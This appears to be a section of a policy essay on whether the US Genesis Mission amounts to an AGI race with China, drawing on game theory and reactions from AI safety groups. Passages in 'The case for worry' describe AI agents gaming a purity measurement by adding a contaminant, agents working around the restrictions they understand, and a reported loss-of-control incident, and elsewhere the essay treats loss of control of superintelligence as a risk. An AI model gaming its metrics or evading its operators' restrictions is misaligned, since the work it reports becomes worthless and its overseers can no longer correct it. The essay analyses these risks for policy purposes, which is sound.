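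An open race could also have partners. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) explains that some advocates want a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence before China does. Japan's participation is therefore some evidence that the Mission's scientific work is genuine, but hardly any evidence against an open race.

### How a science program could speed up a race

Other governments have to prepare for what the Mission might be, even if it is only a science program. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. One country takes a step to make itself safer, its rivals can't be sure the step is harmless, and their response leaves everyone less safe.

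In the late 1950s, for example, many American leaders feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built up its own force.

A Chinese defense planner could find reasons to worry about the Mission. The order describes a race for dominance, several frontier companies are taking part, and some of the work is classified. CSIS says the administration presents the Mission as a way to restore American technological leadership against China. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* (2026) contrasts the department's talk of scientific discovery with the weapons work among its first public challenges. The planner can't inspect that work and may decide it is safer to assume the worst.

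Li writes that the order acknowledges that American science lags behind China's, but also notes that the order doesn't name any country. This is a small example of how suspicion can affect a reading, and a worried general could read China into the text just as a specialist did.

Li and Yang's study of Stargate shows how an American announcement can feed into Chinese policy. The study came out of a project on national science planning that China's science ministry had commissioned. Li and Yang concluded that Stargate was a serious challenge to China and recommended more research funding, work on core technologies and efforts to attract talent from abroad. Researchers could easily write a similar report about the Mission, whatever it was actually doing.

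So far there is little sign that China is in an all-out race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that the AI competition lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. It also finds that China's public statements and behavior do not obviously suggest that it wants to reach superintelligence first, but warns that China may feel forced to race if the idea of a race takes hold.

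Their evidence about the United States is mixed as well. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration has loosened export controls, allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that put winning a race to AGI above everything else would be unlikely to allow those sales.

Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the Tsinghua collection about military AI, argues that the United States and China both want to use AI to change the balance of power in their own favor, which makes their rivalry more harmful than a "security dilemma." Qi thinks that term is wrong here because it normally describes countries that would be satisfied with the current balance if they could trust each other. If Qi is right, better information about the Mission would calm fears of a hidden AGI program but would not end the competition.

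The Mission is probably a minor cause of Chinese fears, because even if Congress canceled it, Chinese planners would still have to prepare for the frontier AI companies' success.

### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman wrote their paper soon after the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. They focus on superintelligence and argue that the reasons for racing to build it are also reasons not to.

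They accept two assumptions that advocates of a race usually make. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. That would require superintelligence to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up and to be able to defeat their nuclear deterrents. The second is that governments put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.

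If both assumptions hold, an American project would threaten China's survival, and China might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could avoid that risk in only a few cases. China might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be nobody to race. The United States might hide its project, but the construction and electricity use would probably give it away. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to slow down for safety. Weak security would let China steal the research and erase the American lead, while security strong enough to prevent theft would give China more reason to attack.

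A country that avoided war could still lose control of the system it built. A decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Losing control would be especially dangerous if the system could defeat every army.

Even a controlled superintelligence would be dangerous at home. The few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, and could use it to destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

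Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. The table uses the paper's illustrative scores, with the American score first.

| | China holds back | China races |
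|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The paper's table reverses the two unequal outcomes. If the row player's score is listed first, as is usual, holding back would be the best choice in every case, which contradicts the paper's explanation.

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that even far from perfect inspections could make an agreement work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

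An advocate of racing could reply that these scores make falling behind look almost harmless. A country that holds back while its rival races gets 0, only one point less than if both race, but the case for racing depends on the belief that falling behind would be catastrophic. If falling behind scored −50 instead, the United States should hold back only if it were more than 86 percent sure that China would too.

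Katzke and Futerman could answer that a race between both sides might be nearly as catastrophic as losing one. If a two-sided race scored −40, the required confidence would fall to about 56 percent. The result therefore depends on how much worse losing a race is than taking part in one, which is the main point in dispute.

Their argument about war is also open to question. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that seems harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

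Verification has become harder since Katzke and Futerman wrote. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. By 2026, frontier companies were using the same general models for their customers and for their own AI research. A satellite can find a large data center but can't show what its chips are training.

### Does the trap apply to the Mission?

Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from an effort to keep a general technological lead, which they say need not involve such a race. The Mission's known work mostly fits the second description. Better reactors, materials and weapon parts could strengthen the United States over many years, but they wouldn't suddenly disable China's nuclear forces, so China would have little reason to risk a war over them. Li seems to see the competition similarly, as a "protracted war" rather than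 a sprint.

The trap could still apply if China came to believe that the Mission was an attempt to build superintelligence. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous. A government that cares only about survival would build it. If China's leaders reasoned the same way, they would start building once they put the chance of an American superintelligence above 10 percent. Wartime language that raised their estimate from 8 to 12 percent would change their decision, even if the American program stayed the same.

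Solstice could raise that estimate more than any speech. The computer would be nearly frontier-scale and linked to a department that also designs nuclear weapons, and there is no public list of who will use it. The department could reassure other governments with little effort by publishing how much time each project gets on the machine.

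## How do American AI safety advocates and other critics read it?

American groups that worry about advanced AI mostly welcomed the Mission or said little about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for safeguards on AI, praised the order on the day Trump signed it. Its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, described it as "pulling on every lever to put AI to use for good". If officials carried it out correctly, he said, it could speed up breakthroughs that would otherwise take years or decades.

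ARI also took some of the credit. Its launch-day statement, MacKenzie's *Trump Announces Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI*, notes that the order includes priorities ARI had suggested for the AI Action Plan, such as research on substitutes for rare-earth metals. That gave ARI a reason to judge the order generously, but it would hardly have claimed a part in what it saw as a race to AGI. The statement doesn't mention AGI.

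### What other groups said about the Mission

The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, saw the Mission as a chance for the government to learn to oversee AI-driven science. Sokhansanj and Arnold were mainly concerned about biology, where tools that speed up drug development could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. In May 2025 Trump had ordered new federal policies on risky biological research and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Several were still unfinished by December, and Sokhansanj and Arnold hoped the Mission would push officials to complete them.

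They also identified a gap in oversight that the Mission could widen. Federal rules can govern government-funded research, but a private scientist might take a model from the Platform and use it in a laboratory that gets no federal money. A company could also build its own version of the Platform entirely outside federal oversight. These worries are about who can use powerful scientific tools, and would arise even if nobody were trying to build AGI.

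The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a harder critic to satisfy because it wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads its work on AI and national security, discussed the order on CNN. According to FLI's newsletter *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), he said the Mission could set a positive precedent for developing useful AI tools. He also called for congressional oversight and guardrails against dual-use risks, in which people use beneficial research to cause harm.

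The same newsletter promoted a petition with more than 120,000 signatures against building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. It also described a talk in which FLI's president, Max Tegmark, argued for "Tool AI", the helpful kind that he says most people want. Chaudhry's comment suggests that FLI saw the Mission as a possible source of such tools, not as part of the race it wants to stop.

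Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, also welcomed the Mission. "I'm all for trying," he wrote in *AI 144 Thanks for the Models*, published the week of the order. He guessed that most of the benefit would come from making datasets available, and thought cheap computing could help scientists who couldn't otherwise afford it. He agreed with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had worked on the AI Action Plan, that people concerned about frontier AI broadly supported the Mission. Ball had a stake in the administration's policies, but Mowshowitz is one of those concerned people and had no obvious reason to exaggerate their support.

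Mowshowitz's one complaint was about the name. In the *Star Trek* films, the Genesis Device brings a dead planet to life but would destroy everything on an inhabited one. He wished officials had thought harder about the films before choosing the name.

Critics concerned about science were harsher. Big Think saw "risks and hazards" to the country's scientific future, and IFP wanted Congress to insist on concrete goals before supporting the Mission. These critics, like those whose complaints about diverted research money Gil disputed, assume that the Mission is a science program and question whether it is a good one.

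### How much does silence show?

ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaign to ban or halt the development of superintelligence, do not appear to have commented on the Mission. In June 2026 ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, called for a global ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), but his argument concerned superintelligence in general.

Their silence is some evidence that they did not think the government was racing to superintelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group like ControlAI would stay silent about 20 percent of the government programs it considered such races and 70 percent of large AI-for-science programs. Its silence would then be 3.5 times as likely if it saw the Mission as a science program rather than a race. PauseAI's silence would add less evidence, because the two groups follow the same news and probably influence each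 other.

They may also have been busy, because in the weeks around the order OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new models, and AI companies were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws. FLI's next newsletter, *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), did not mention the Mission, but it quoted FLI's head of US policy calling a different Trump order, against state AI laws, "a gift for Silicon Valley oligarchs". If FLI's staff had thought the White House was also starting a Manhattan Project for AGI, they would probably have made time to criticize that too.

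The silence is much weaker evidence about a hidden program, since these groups have no access to classified work. Most early reactions also came before the public knew which projects the department would fund, so they are judgments of the order and its announced plans.

### The case for worry

A safety advocate could still make a serious case against the Mission, starting with the wartime language. CAFE thought it telling that Trump compared the Mission to a bomb project rather than to the Human Genome Project. Officials who believe they are in a war may treat safety checks as delays.

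The order's protections also mostly address threats from people. They cover classified information, cybersecurity, suppliers and the vetting of outside users, which should help keep spies and thieves away from the Platform. The order has no provision on loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't easily stop or correct it. A vetted scientist on a secure network could still start an agent that behaves badly.

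This matters more because the Mission is supposed to automate much of the research process, which would give people fewer chances to notice a mistake. *Trump Administration launches AI-focused ‘Genesis Mission’*, from COSSA, an association of social science organizations, quotes the order's plan for agents that "test new hypotheses" and "automate research workflows".

A team might ask AI agents to find a way to extract a metal at higher purity, using an instrument that estimates purity from the color of a solution. If a contaminant also produces the color that indicates high purity, the agents may learn to add it. Their scores would improve while the metal got worse, and the robots might run hundreds of experiments before anyone checked a sample by another method. This would waste a few weeks if the metal were magnesium, but a similar error with plutonium or a virus could be dangerous, and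 it would not require an AI anywhere near AGI.

More capable agents could cause worse problems, because they might work around restrictions they understand. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter reported a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The Mission also uses OpenAI's models, and connecting a model to laboratory equipment doesn't remove any faults it already has.

Some critics worry about the government instead of the AI. *Trump Launches Genesis Mission*, a news digest from the Improve the News Foundation, summarizes an unsigned view that Trump's AI orders are creating "a surveillance state disguised as progress" by combining huge amounts of federal data. This charge is weak against the Mission, because the datasets its researchers are known to be preparing are mostly about things like particle collisions and materials tests. It would be more serious if the health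 data other agencies have offered could identify patients.

### What defenders can reply

Defenders can point out that most of the models Mission teams train are narrow. A model that predicts the pulses of an X-ray laser cannot pursue a plan, so it is almost impossible to lose control of it in the way safety advocates fear. This answers the worry about the scientific models but not the worry about the agents, which mostly rely on companies' general models for reasoning.

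The laboratories' security rules address concerns about AI agents better than they first seem to, because an account that can't open classified files or operate a certain machine has the same limits whether a person or an AI is using it. In a passage of his launch-week newsletter that isn't about the Mission, Mowshowitz discusses a proposal from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, to base what an AI system may access on where and how people are using it. He expected everyone to agree with this and then ignore it "the moment it is convenient".

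The Mission has adopted some limits of this kind, including human approval of Genesis-Science-1's safety decisions and the pre-release tests in the department's sample data agreement. These rules came months after the order and address some of what Chaudhry, Sokhansanj and Arnold had asked for. But they depend on officials' choices, and Congress has not written them into law.

A third defense is that the Mission gives the public an alternative to private AI companies. *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research* (Kara, 2025), from a British institute, lists less dependence on "private monopolies" among the Mission's aims, but also warns about concentrated computing. So far the Mission is a weak alternative, because its scientists rely on the companies' best models and on billions of dollars in pledged credits and tools. Genesis-Science-1 may reduce that dependence, but the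 department could not recall copies of the model's open weights if someone found a dangerous use for them.

The Mission could do more for safety by teaching federal employees how advanced AI behaves. Marsh argues in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that only a handful of people in the federal government understood the situation in 2025. The piece is a guest post on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the path to superintelligence. Marsh thinks the White House and the Commerce Department, which tests frontier models and controls chip exports, would benefit most from more expertise. Scientists who learned about agents at Argonne or Los Alamos would help only if those offices hired or consulted them.

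### Would supporters of a state AGI project count it?

People who want or expect a government AGI project have a clearer idea of what one should include than most critics do. Aschenbrenner's essay *The Project* mentions something similar to the Mission, a public cloud "with a few hundred million in compute for academics", as one of several policy ideas that are well-intentioned but, in Aschenbrenner's view, miss what is coming. The department's $320 million for the American Science Cloud and ModCon is close to that description. *Situational Awareness* instead predicts that the final stage of AGI development will happen in a SCIF, a room built for handling classified information.

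The Harrises might be more interested because the Energy Department runs the Mission, but the department has not built the heavily guarded data center they wanted. Chessen and Martell would recognize more of their own plan in the Mission, but that plan was much larger and its stated goal was AGI.

Marsh usefully sorts the possibilities into four plans. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down and check each other's compliance. In Plan B, the US government commits major national resources to a race, tries to build a lead of at least a year, and then uses that time to make AI safe. It might also sabotage Chinese projects. Plans C and D are races between private companies with little government involvement. The companies in Plan C try to gain time for safety work, while the leading company in Plan D is not concerned about it.

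The Mission would not satisfy Plan B, because it isn't building a lead in general AI or doing safety research on the scale the plan requires. A supporter of Plan B could at most call it preparation. Marsh considered Plans C and D the most likely, and so expected companies to do the racing. The post may predate the order, so it is better evidence of how people around the AI Futures Project saw the race than of how they saw the Mission.

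### Who did the 2026 debate treat as racing?

The American debate about AI safety became much louder in 2026, and most of it was about companies. In May Anthony Aguirre, by then FLI's president, said that no single company should decide alone whether to release a model that could undermine national security. He was responding to reports that the White House might create a group to oversee tests of powerful models, and called the idea "enormously encouraging" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). FLI was asking the government to do more about AI, not accusing it of building AGI.

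That month Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, appeared on the *Clearer Thinking* podcast. The episode, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), starts from the question of what the leading AI companies are trying to build. Later in the year, the debate was again about what was happening inside a company, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. His resignation set off what Mowshowitz described in *AI 185 Preference Cascade* as an avalanche of people saying openly that AI might kill everyone.

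On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories were closer to frontier training than almost anyone else.

A request to the government doesn't prove the government isn't racing. During the Cold War, campaigners asked Washington to stop an arms race it was taking part in. But the employees wanted to slow the automation of AI research, which was mainly happening at their own companies. They also had reason to focus on their employers, and few would have known about a classified project elsewhere.

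The AI Futures Project published its own proposal the same month, titled *AI 2040: Plan A* according to Lawfare. Axios' *First look* reports that it would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would continue to improve their models slowly, "instead of racing each other in secrecy". They would have to disclose everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their work. The government would negotiate and enforce the deal.

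By September the heads of several leading companies were also calling for a slowdown. In response to a statement by world leaders that month, FLI urged pressure on AI companies to limit their use of AI to improve AI. Slowing only the companies would have made little sense to these advocates if they had believed that the Energy Department was running a rival AGI program, because the government could then have overtaken the companies.

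A verified slowdown would still affect the Mission. Marsh proposes a registry of where AI chips are and who owns them, which would include Solstice once it was built. Marsh also wants equipment that would let a data center run approved models but not train new ones. If officials installed it on the Mission's computers without exceptions, scientists could keep using Claude or ChatGPT but could no longer train models of fusion or the power grid. Allowing that training would require inspectors to confirm that a large scientific model was not a general-purpose one, which is harder than confirming that nobody is training anything.
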